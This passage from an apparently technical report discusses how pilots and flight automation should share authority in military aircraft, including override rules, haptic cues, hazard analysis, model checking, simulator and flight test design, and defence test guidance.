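Human takeover reduced the tracking error by about 27% in the best case. Tracking error did not differ meaningfully between the immediate alert and the one based on control travel, but the latter gave a smoother transition. The late alert's figure of 216 overstates how rough the handover was, because it covers the ten seconds after the fault and the autopilot was still flying, with difficulty, for more than six of them. With a milder fault and only three volunteers, the timing of the alert made no clear difference.

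None of these volunteers was fighting the autopilot, so the experiment is better evidence for early handover from a failing system than for any rule about handling a conflict.

### May the automation act again after a pilot has countered it?

Protection has to work more than once because a hazard can return. If an F-16 pilot loses consciousness again after Auto GCAS flies a recovery, the system has to be able to fly another.

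Repeated MCAS activations were harmful because each one left some trim behind. If each activation adds r degrees and the pilot then removes p, the stabilizer has moved n(r − p) degrees after n activations. An authority rule must limit this total to what the pilot can counteract with the elevator.

A pilot's opposition is also evidence that the automation may be wrong about the situation. A function that only improves handling should stay off once a pilot has countered it, because losing it does little harm. But ground collision avoidance should be able to act again after a pilot cancels a recovery, though only on a new prediction of a collision, because a pilot who wrongly cancels one recovery may be the one who most needs the next.

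### May the automation store commands the pilot cannot see?

Autopilots have a good reason to accumulate commands. If fuel drains unevenly or an engine fails, a controller that reacts only to the present error will settle slightly off its target. Adding up the error over time removes that offset, and automatic trim does the same mechanically.

The trouble begins when the error persists because a pilot is causing it on purpose. The remedy is to stop accumulating during an override. If I is the stored command, e is the error and k sets how fast the command builds up, then

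dI/dt = ke normally, and dI/dt = 0 while a pilot is opposing the automation.

In the invented Cyclone example, software that detected the override after one second and stopped accumulating would leave the pilot 23 of his 25 degrees of nose-up command, however long the turn lasted.

Eraslan and colleagues' adaptive autopilot handles its actuators' limits similarly. When the aircraft cannot deliver what the autopilot commands, the software relaxes its target so the error stays small. In a second experiment, with a simulated F-16, the person let the autopilot fly and used a lever to set how far it should stay from those limits. This also prevents a force-fight conflict, because only one controller moves the control surfaces.

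If the software freezes the stored command, a hand resting on the stick could stop the autopilot from correcting a slow drift in altitude. The software therefore has to distinguish light contact from a pilot opposing the autopilot, and alert the crew if the aircraft leaves its selected path.

### When may the automation lock the pilot out?

The best case for lock-out is still the F-16 tests, in which even a brief override could ruin a recovery.

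The F-35A and an earlier Watchkeeper, WK031, are the counterexamples. In both, the software commanded the nose down at the wrong moment and nobody could overrule it.

The cases support lock-out only under narrow conditions. The hazard must be one that no pilot would choose, and independent sensors must agree on it. The intervention must be short and leave no lasting trim change. It should block only the inputs that would spoil the recovery, and the pilot should be able to cancel it with a deliberate action. Auto GCAS comes close to meeting all of these conditions, while MCAS failed most of them.

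Designers of military aircraft have a further reason for caution. Altunkaya, Erol and colleagues (2024) warn in *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection* that protection features may significantly affect an aircraft's agility. A fighter's normal manoeuvres to evade a missile may reach limits that an airliner never approaches.

### How should the loser find out?

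Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways to share control. In direct sharing, also called haptic shared control, the human and the computer move the same wheel or stick, so the human can feel the automation's inputs and each can respond to the other's force. In indirect sharing, software combines their commands after the human has moved the control. Airbus envelope protection is indirect, so the pilot cannot feel it through the stick.

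*Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of making that protection perceptible in a simulated aircraft similar to an A320. All participants were licensed pilots, but only the first group flew Airbus aircraft professionally.

The first design gave pilots a tick through the stick when the aircraft left its safe envelope, then stiffened the stick near the limit and moved its neutral position. Eleven Airbus pilots flew approaches with windshear or icing. They liked the cues, but their safety margins, performance and workload did not change significantly.

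The second used only vibrations, shaped so the pilot could feel which way to move the stick. Twenty-four private pilots recovering from windshear near the ground lost an average of 294 metres without the vibrations and 286 metres with them, which is no real difference. Pilots who had the vibrations seemed to learn faster, but the statistical tests did not confirm this.

The third design stiffened the stick against a harmful input and moved it towards the correct one. On their first windshear encounter, pilots with this guidance lost an average of 316 metres of altitude, compared with 394 for those with no cues and 400 for those with vibrations. They also exceeded the angle-of-attack limit less than the vibration group did. The difference from the group without cues was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope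 Protection* gives a detailed account of the study, which involved 36 private pilots.

When the researchers removed the guidance after four runs, performance immediately got worse. The pilots who had never had any cues had learned to fly about as safely as the others. Dependence on guidance is a serious drawback in a military aircraft, because battle damage could remove it just when the aircraft becomes hardest to fly. Wrong guidance from a faulty sensor would be even worse. On the 737 MAX, a stick guided by the faulty angle-of-attack reading would have pushed the pilots in the wrong direction.

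Pilots also learn only part of what they need to know from the force on the controls. Ellerbroek, Rodriguez y Martin and colleagues (2015) found that people using a similar stick could tell when the protection was limiting them, but could not consistently identify changes in the aircraft's condition. Similarly, the pilots at Nagoya and Sumburgh felt heavy columns but did not identify the cause.

Control feel is probably best used to make it obvious that the automation is active before a conflict starts. On Gulfstream's G500 and G600 business jets, the autopilot moves both sidesticks as it flies, so a pilot who thinks it is off can see that it is on. Once a conflict has begun, a short spoken message should identify what is opposing the pilot and the remedy, such as "autopilot on, press disconnect". Startled pilots can miss speech, as the pilots at Sumburgh missed the chime, so the message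 should support an authority rule that works without it.

### What military requirements leave open

The US military's airworthiness handbook, *MIL-HDBK-516B*, lists what engineers must verify before an aircraft is fit to fly. A later edition has replaced this one, which dates from 2008. Three of its criteria bear on authority:

- Engaging or disengaging an augmentation or active control function must not cause unsafe transients, meaning sudden motions of the aircraft.
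- The aircraft must respond safely in every axis to commands from its flight path guidance.
- All transitions to and from normal guidance modes must be safe.

These criteria do not define "safe" numerically, set a disconnect force, or limit how far trim may run during an override. A test of the disconnect alone could also miss the danger. When the first officer at Nagoya switched the autopilots off, he was still pushing, so the aircraft did not jolt, but it was almost unflyable.

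For autonomous control, the handbook requires stability that is safe for the mission "under normal operating conditions". It has "TBD" in place of its usual list of supporting military standards and refers the reader to a technical contact.

*MIL-C-18244A(WEP)*, an older specification for automatic flight control systems, required that switching to external guidance change the load by no more than 0.05 g and the roll attitude by no more than 1 degree. But these limits applied when the guidance was commanding nothing. In a force-fight conflict, the pilot's and the automation's commands are far apart, so meeting the limits is weak evidence of how the aircraft would behave.

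Detailed design requirements for flight control systems are now in an industry standard. The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) closed the military's own specification to new designs and directed them to the SAE standard. The old specification counted "logic switching", a term that would cover an authority rule, as part of the flight control system.

Its successor, SAE International's *AS94900A Vehicle Management Systems* (2018), sets requirements for designing, installing and testing the flight control functions of piloted military aircraft, and offers guidance on interfaces with other aircraft systems. That scope fits a conventional fighter, but it fits an optionally piloted helicopter or an AI agent less clearly. The helicopter can fly with a crew one day and without one the next, and the agent may be part of a separate mission system that sends commands across an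 interface. A programme office would therefore need to write its own override requirement into the contract, similar to the one in civil rule 25.1329(l) for airliner autopilots.

### A worked rule

Consider a fly-by-wire military transport that can fly with two pilots or none. Its two active sidesticks are linked, move with the autopilot and have sensors that detect a pilot's hand. The aircraft also has automatic trim and a ground collision recovery system. A remote operator can change its goals but cannot move its control surfaces directly.

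The rules below cover pitch. The numbers are invented, and the programme would have to set the real values through the tests described in the next section. If two rules conflict, the one listed first applies.

| | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent sensors disagree about height, attitude or airspeed | No automatic function that uses the disputed data may block or replace a pilot's command. A voice names the lost protection. |
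| 2 | A recovery started now would only just clear the ground, and no pilot has cancelled it | The recovery system flies the aircraft. It accepts a harder pull, ignores light pushes, leaves the stabilizer alone and stops once the aircraft is clear. |
| 3 | A pilot presses the cancel switch or pushes with 20 pounds (9 kg) during a recovery | The recovery stops. It can act again only after the predicted path has been clear for five seconds. |
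| 4 | Something moves a stick against the autopilot, but no hand is on it | The autopilot stays on. The aircraft ignores that stick, unlinks it from the other and announces which one it is. |
| 5 | A pilot opposes the autopilot with more than 3 pounds (1.4 kg) | Automatic trim stops, and the autopilot's stored pitch command freezes. |
| 6 | That force exceeds 12 pounds (5 kg), or stays above 3 pounds for two seconds | The autopilot disconnects in pitch and stays off until a pilot re-engages it. Roll and speed control continue. A voice announces "manual pitch". |
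| 7 | The two pilots oppose each other with more than 12 pounds for one second | The sticks separate. The aircraft follows the designated flying pilot unless the other presses a priority button. A voice states which way each stick is pointing. |
| 8 | A remote command arrives | With pilots aboard, it appears as a request. Otherwise the aircraft checks it against its present state, then follows it or returns the reason for refusing. |

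At Nagoya, the first officer was pushing with about 20 kg of force, so he would have met the threshold in rule 6 at once. If the software took half a second to confirm the force, the stabilizer would have moved about 0.2 degrees instead of 7. In the Cyclone's turn, rule 5 would have stopped the bias from growing, and rule 6 would have ended the airspeed mode's control of pitch within two seconds. On the 737 MAX, rule 1 would have kept MCAS off.

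The Voyager case is harder for these rules to handle. Rule 4 would have kept the autopilot flying when the camera first pushed the stick. But if the captain had then seized the jammed stick and switched the autopilot off, the sensor would have detected his hand and, under Rule 7, the aircraft would have followed his stick into a dive until the co-pilot pressed the priority button. Giving the monitoring pilot priority would fix that case, but it would also let a startled colleague take control from a pilot who was flying correctly, as the ATR's captain might have done near Sydney.

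## How to test shared control before an aircraft enters service

A pilot and an automatic trim system can each work correctly alone and still lose control of an aircraft together. Suppose a pilot pushes just hard enough to keep a steady nose-down command N, while the trim runs at a speed proportional to the elevator load it is trying to relieve. If s is the nose-up trim so far, with everything in degrees of stabilizer, the pilot's push has to equal N + s. The trim therefore moves at

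ds/dt = k(N + s), which gives s = N(e^(kt) − 1).

The pilot holds a constant push when the trim is off, and the trim settles when nobody is pushing, but when both act, the trim grows exponentially. With illustrative values of 2 degrees for N and 0.1 per second for k, the stabilizer moves 3.4 degrees against the pilot in 10 seconds and 12.8 degrees in 20 seconds, as long as the motor can keep up. Testing the pilot and the trim separately would not reveal this instability, because it exists only when they respond to each other.

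### Hazard analysis for several controllers

Traditional hazard analysis looks mainly for parts that might fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, explains for practitioners, also looks for unsafe control in systems whose parts all work. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback they get.
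3. For each command, ask whether it would be unsafe to give it, not give it, give it too early or late, or stop it too soon or late.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could arise, and write requirements to prevent it.

The third step normally examines one controller's commands at a time. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) extends it to combinations of controllers' commands. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, plus eight cases that depend on which command starts or stops first.

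Take nose-down elevator and nose-up stabilizer trim as the two commands, in an aircraft that needs to descend. A pilot and an autopilot can each give both. These are five of the 16 combinations:

| Pilot | Autopilot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Nobody starts the descent |
| Nose-down elevator | Neither | Normal manual flight |
| Nose-down elevator | Nose-up trim | The conflict at Nagoya |
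| Nose-up trim | Nose-down elevator | The same conflict reversed, which may stay hidden until the autopilot disconnects |
| Both | Neither | The pilot opposes himself, as near Orly in 1994 |

The timing cases also include the danger of the pilot letting go of the controls. The nose rises even if the trim had already stopped, because the stabilizer stays where the trim left it. An analyst who tracked only the commands would miss this, so the control structure has to include the stabilizer's position.

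For the last step, Kopeikin and colleagues define nine kinds of interaction that analysts can use as prompts. They include shared authority, transfer of authority and "cognitive alignment", which concerns whether the controllers understand the situation the same way. In the Nagoya case, these prompts might lead an analyst to ask whether the pilot knows the autopilot is on, and whether the trim logic receives any signal of the pilot's push. If the trim logic receives no such signal, the analyst can write a requirement for trim to stop when a pilot opposes it, and testers can then check that requirement.

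The number of combinations grows quickly. With n controllers and m commands each, there are 2^(nm) combinations, so two pilots, an autopilot and a remote operator with three commands each have 4,096. Kopeikin's team developed an algorithm to manage this growth and automate part of the search. In the later thesis *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin applied the full method, STPA-Teaming, to crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, though a second analysis may find something new whatever the method.

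STPA does not estimate how likely a conflict is or how fast it develops, and it covers only the controllers and commands in the analyst's diagram. On the Cyclone, STPA's standard question about whether a command lasts too long could have led engineers to ask about long overrides, but it would not have shown them that large pedal inputs could produce a nose-down bias.

### Model checking for mode confusion

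Force-fight conflicts often start when a pilot is mistaken about the automation's mode. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) showed how a computer can search for such mistakes. Test pilots have time to try only a small fraction of the ways a pilot and an autopilot can interact. Model checking replaces the real pilot with a much cruder model, but it explores every possible sequence of events in that model.

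Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, armed the function that makes the autopilot level off at a selected altitude. Just after 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered its levelling-off mode and disarmed the function, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off mode. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

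Rushby modelled the autopilot and the pilot's likely expectations as two sets of states, and required them to agree:

pilot expects to level off = (capture is armed) or (mode is altitude capture).

The software found this sequence in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects to level off | Aircraft will level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
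| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts climb rate | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

Two other researchers had already found the problem by hand and proposed a repair. When Rushby added their repair to his model, the software found a second problem. If the pilot selected altitude hold, the autopilot would now disarm capture while the pilot still expected it to be armed. Fixing that exposed a third problem, with the button that arms capture. After one more change, the software searched all seven states of the model and found no disagreement between the pilot's expectations and the autopilot.

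Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, so the result is evidence for the method, not a finding about the MD-88. The model also left out forces, elapsed time and the limits of a pilot's attention. A similar model of the Cyclone's modes would have had no accumulating bias for the software to find. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined the method with simulations that run over time, which could cover part of that gap.

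### Petri nets and ten pilots who knew what was coming

Predicting a conflict does not show how pilots will handle it, so Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais tested their predictions in a flight simulator (*Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, 2014).

A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens mark the current states, and an event can happen only if the right tokens are in place. The researchers used one token for the autopilot's state and another for what the pilot knew about it. When the autopilot changed mode without the pilot noticing, only the autopilot's token moved. Any event that required both tokens in the old state then became impossible, and the software could detect that deadlock without needing a list of every possible misunderstanding.

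The team designed an autopilot based on several real ones and found three such deadlocks. Ten light-aircraft pilots then flew a scenario containing all three.

| Conflict | Pilots who met it | Noticed | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to level off near maximum speed, but the autopilot climbed to avoid an overspeed | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| A brief overspeed disconnected the autopilot, and the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnect warning | 10 | 10 | 7 |
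| Told to descend near maximum speed, but the autopilot levelled off | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The researchers had told these pilots the purpose of the experiment, taught them the autopilot's logic, and had them practise recovering from all three situations shortly before the test. Yet in the first conflict, eight of the nine climbed towards traffic 600 feet above. All eight said afterwards that they had not noticed the mode change, including one whom the researchers had recorded as reacting to it. They had been busy entering instructions from air traffic control.

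In the second conflict, the pilots took between 3 and 37 seconds to make their first relevant input, with a median of 14 seconds. The correct response was to press the autopilot button. Two of the three pilots who failed had reacted within 10 seconds, so reacting quickly did not ensure a correct response. In the third conflict, only one pilot understood what had happened, and the rest thought the autopilot had failed.

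The Petri net did not distinguish among the three conflicts, although they affected the pilots very differently. Pizziol and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may not find every conflict. The method is best used to choose scenarios for simulator trials. The pilots had less experience with automation than airline crews, and they all faced the conflicts in the same order, so their success rates would not transfer directly to an airliner or a military transport.

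### Simulator trials with unbriefed crews

A test pilot who knows a fault is coming can show whether an aircraft is recoverable, but finding out whether an ordinary crew would recover it requires crews who do not know what the trial is about.

When testers insert an autopilot failure, the FAA expects them to normally allow at least one second for the pilot to recognise it, before adding any reaction time. Movement of the column alone does not count as recognition. One second is the minimum for the test, and real crews can take much longer.

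The Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* describes a study of 16 pilots in an A320 simulator, in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed. Gillen, who tested 40 two-pilot crews in a full flight simulator, cited earlier work suggesting that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, the Foundation reported. At the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second, trim would move 0.8 degrees in 3 seconds, 3.8 degrees in 14 seconds and 8.1 degrees in 30 seconds.

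An assumption about response time can also determine how strictly regulators treat a design. Boeing assumed pilots would counter MCAS within 4 seconds, but a 10-second response would have made the failure "catastrophic", according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. In December 2019, airline crews flew simulated failures like those in the two MAX crashes. They must have heard about the accidents, but Claims Journal (2020) reports that they still made several procedural mistakes, and the FAA asked for more tests. A General Aviation Manufacturers Association working group later made recommendations on response time and the use of representative pilots (GAMA, 2023).

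No single response time would suit every aircraft. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reviewed 20 incident reports and five accidents. It found that experience helped crews manage a malfunction and that time pressure affected their responses, but it did not measure how long crews took. A programme therefore needs to measure response times with its own crews and cockpit.

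To make a trial realistic, the organisers could recruit pilots from operational squadrons, including recently qualified ones, and tell them they are evaluating something else, such as a navigation display. The conflict with the automation should occur when the crew is busy. Recorders should capture control forces, trim, height and the first corrective action. As soon as the run ends, and before anyone explains the trial, an interviewer should ask each pilot separately what was opposing the aircraft's controls.

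Such trials are expensive because a crew can be fully surprised only once, so each conflict needs new crews. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, use an FAA definition of unexpected events as those that surprise pilots "by violating expectations", and a crew's expectations change after the first run. Testing three conflicts with 20 crews each would take 60 crews. Even if all 20 crews recovered from one conflict, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate would be nearly 14%. A trial of this size can expose a bad design but is too small to show that failures are as rare as safety rules require.

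The simulator must also reproduce the conflict accurately. The FAA asks manufacturers to compare a simulator's control response with flight-test results and to check how its instruments and displays respond to failures. The F-35 crash at Eglin showed why accuracy matters, because pilots recovered from the same landing in a simulator that did not match the aircraft.

### Flight tests that reduce the margin in steps

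The FAA also describes how to test an override in flight. The pilot pushes or pulls on each axis where the autopilot can disconnect, then repeats the input with the force building faster each time. The testers examine what happens when the force begins and when the pilot lets go. The pilot also holds a force just below the disconnect threshold to check that the trim does not run against that force. If the autopilot never disconnects under force, the pilot overrides it "for an extended period of time", presses the disconnect button and assesses the resulting motion.

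This procedure would very likely have exposed the opposing trim at Nagoya and Sumburgh. Even if the guidance had applied to military helicopters, the procedure might have missed the Cyclone's bias because it calls for inputs on one axis at a time.

Long overrides are risky to fly, so testers should work up to them gradually. The F-16 crews testing Auto GCAS planned to cut the remaining reaction time in stages, from 4 seconds to 1.5. Override tests should gradually increase the opposition that builds up from the stabilizer's movement and any command stored in the software. A crew could start at 15,000 feet with a 1-second override, then try 2, 5, 15 and 60 seconds.

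After each run, engineers would compare the stabilizer position and stored command with the simulator's prediction. They would stop if the measurements differed from the prediction by more than 20%, or if the stabilizer had moved more than 1 degree against the pilot. Once the results matched, the crew could repeat the runs above an artificial floor, as the F-16 crews did in 1998, before testing near the ground. The aircraft would also need a cutoff that works independently of the system under test.

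Flight tests measure loads and control feel that a simulator may get wrong, such as the effect of cable stretch on the ATR. But crews cannot safely fly thousands of combinations, and nobody should surprise a test crew with a conflict close to the ground.

### A test matrix for overrides

This example again uses the optionally crewed military transport whose autopilot stops trimming when a pilot opposes it with 3 pounds of force and disconnects at 12 pounds. For simplicity, we assume the same thresholds apply in roll and yaw. The matrix below covers conflicts between one pilot and the autopilot. Ground collision recovery, conflicts between the two pilots, and remote commands would need separate matrices.

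| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged mode | Altitude hold, airspeed hold, climb or descent, approach, landing, go-around | 6 |
| Axis | Pitch, roll, yaw, pitch and yaw together | 4 |
| Direction | Positive or negative, always against the autopilot | 2 |
| Force | 2, 8, 15 or 50 pounds (1, 4, 7 or 23 kg) | 4 |
| Duration | 1, 5, 15 or 60 seconds, ending early on touchdown | 4 |
| Starting height | 300, 3,000 or 30,000 feet | 3 |
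| Sensor fault | None, control force reads zero, wrong airspeed, wrong height | 4 |
| Release | Let go, ease off over three seconds, or press disconnect while still pushing | 3 |

The full matrix has

6 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 27,648 runs.

At the F-16 campaign's pace of about one recovery every five minutes, flying them all would take roughly 2,300 hours.

Testers can first reduce the number of runs by removing impossible cases. The aircraft will not be on approach or going around at 30,000 feet, and it will not be landing at 3,000 feet or above. This rules out four of the 18 pairs of mode and height, which leaves 21,504 runs.

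Long overrides should still be tested, even though the autopilot is expected to disconnect within two seconds. The same expectation left them untested on the Cyclone. If the force sensor reads zero, the autopilot stays on, and these runs show what happens next.

Testers often reduce a test matrix by choosing runs so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Here that might take little more than 24 runs, but that would be too few, because a conflict like the Cyclone's requires an airspeed mode, inputs in two axes, a long override and enough force in the same run. Testing every combination of mode, axis, force and duration takes 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 384 runs, and the testers can vary the other four factors across them.

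Each kind of test can then cover the part of the matrix it suits:

| Stage | Runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation with a scripted pilot | 21,504 | Find the most dangerous combinations |
| Simulator with test pilots | 384, plus the 50 worst from the first stage | Assess control feel and recovery |
| Simulator with unbriefed crews | 60 (three conflicts, 20 crews each) | Measure how ordinary crews respond |
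| Flight | About 40 | Check the simulation against the aircraft |

If each run takes three minutes, 100 copies of the simulation running in parallel could finish the first stage in about 11 hours. The results depend on how the simulated pilots are scripted, so engineers should include pilots who respond late, trim too little or push the wrong way.

### What counts as a pass

The civil rules describe acceptable motion after a disconnect mostly in words, but engineers need numerical limits that fit the particular aircraft. A "minor" transient, for example, is one that does not significantly reduce safety margins and needs only actions well within the crew's capabilities.

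Height lost is the most useful measure, because it reflects both how quickly the pilot responds and how severe the conflict is. The earlier formula for a run-time assurance recovery, D = wT + w²/2a, also applies here, with T as the time until the pilot regains control. Suppose the descent rate w is 10 metres per second (about 2,000 feet per minute) and the upward acceleration a is 5 metres per second squared. If the pilot regains control in 2 seconds, the aircraft loses 30 metres (about 100 feet). If it takes 14 seconds, the median in the second conflict that Pizziol's team tested, the aircraft loses 150 metres (490 feet). From 300 feet, the pilot has about 8 seconds to regain control. Seven of the ten pilots in that test took longer than that to make a relevant input. Their situation was less urgent, so they might have reacted faster near the ground, but a design that relies on pilots identifying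 the problem would have little margin there.

The following limits are invented starting points for the transport with its sensors working:

| Measure | Pass limit |
|---|---|
| Trim against the pilot | No more than 0.2 degrees after the force passes 3 pounds |
| Pilot's remaining control | At least 90% of the normal response, however long the override lasts |
| Time to regain control | Two seconds from the start of firm opposition, without pressing a button |
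| Height lost | No more than 100 feet in runs that start at 300 feet |
| Motion after release | No more than 3 degrees of pitch change in three seconds |
| Unwanted disconnects | None in 100 hours of normal flying with hands resting on the controls |

Tests with a failed sensor could allow looser limits, but the aircraft should still stay clear of the ground and within its structural limits. Unbriefed crews should meet the height limit even if they misidentify the cause. Reaction time alone should not decide a pass, because a quick reaction can still be wrong.

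### What defence test guidance requires

Defence policies on autonomy and AI are much less specific about overrides than the FAA's guidance for airliners. The best-known US policy, Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, was reissued in January 2023. It requires realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But it mainly concerns the use of force, and it sets no test for a pilot and an automatic system giving opposing flight commands. DoD Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A programme office would need to check that manual, and any later revisions of either document, for requirements relevant to overrides.

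The UK's Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI in defence, dates from November 2024. It covers governance and assurance across the Ministry of Defence. It is not a flight-test standard, so it is not a source for a disconnect force or a limit on height lost.

Research on the problem is ahead of the standards. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, applies a version of STPA extended for coordination to a drone certification programme. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), which covers electric vertical take-off aircraft, argues that ensuring that new ways of sharing control are safe requires relevant, reproducible research. Until standards catch up, a military buyer can put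 an override matrix and pass limits into the contract.

### Retesting after an update

A software change meant to remove one conflict can create another, as Rushby found with the proposed autopilot repair. For weapon systems, Directive 3000.09 requires regression tests to check that a change has not damaged existing safety features. It also requires further testing of any new or altered operating state.

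With conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and concentrate their tests there. But retraining a learned controller can change its behaviour in situations that have no obvious connection to the new training data, so repeating only a sample of the old tests is risky. If an update made 20 of the 21,504 runs unsafe, a random sample of 384 would have only about a 30% chance of including any of them.

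Engineers should therefore rerun all the quick tests after every update. Rushby's searches each took no more than a quarter of a second, and the computer simulation of the override matrix could run overnight. Engineers would compare the new results with the old ones and look for runs that still pass but with less margin. Test pilots would then fly the cases that had changed most. Any change to the control laws, the control forces or the authority rule would require new flight tests.

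Run-time assurance can reduce this work, because a separate monitor and backup controller may stay the same when the learned controller changes. Engineers still have to confirm that the backup can recover from any state the new controller puts the aircraft into. They should also count how often the monitor intervenes, since more frequent interventions give any flaw in the backup more chances to affect the flight.

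Results from unbriefed crews may also no longer apply after an update. A crew that has spent a year with one version has learned how hard to push and what the aircraft will do next. If an update changes the disconnect force or the response to a long override, that experience can mislead them. The new trial should include both crews who know the old version well and crews who are new to the aircraft.
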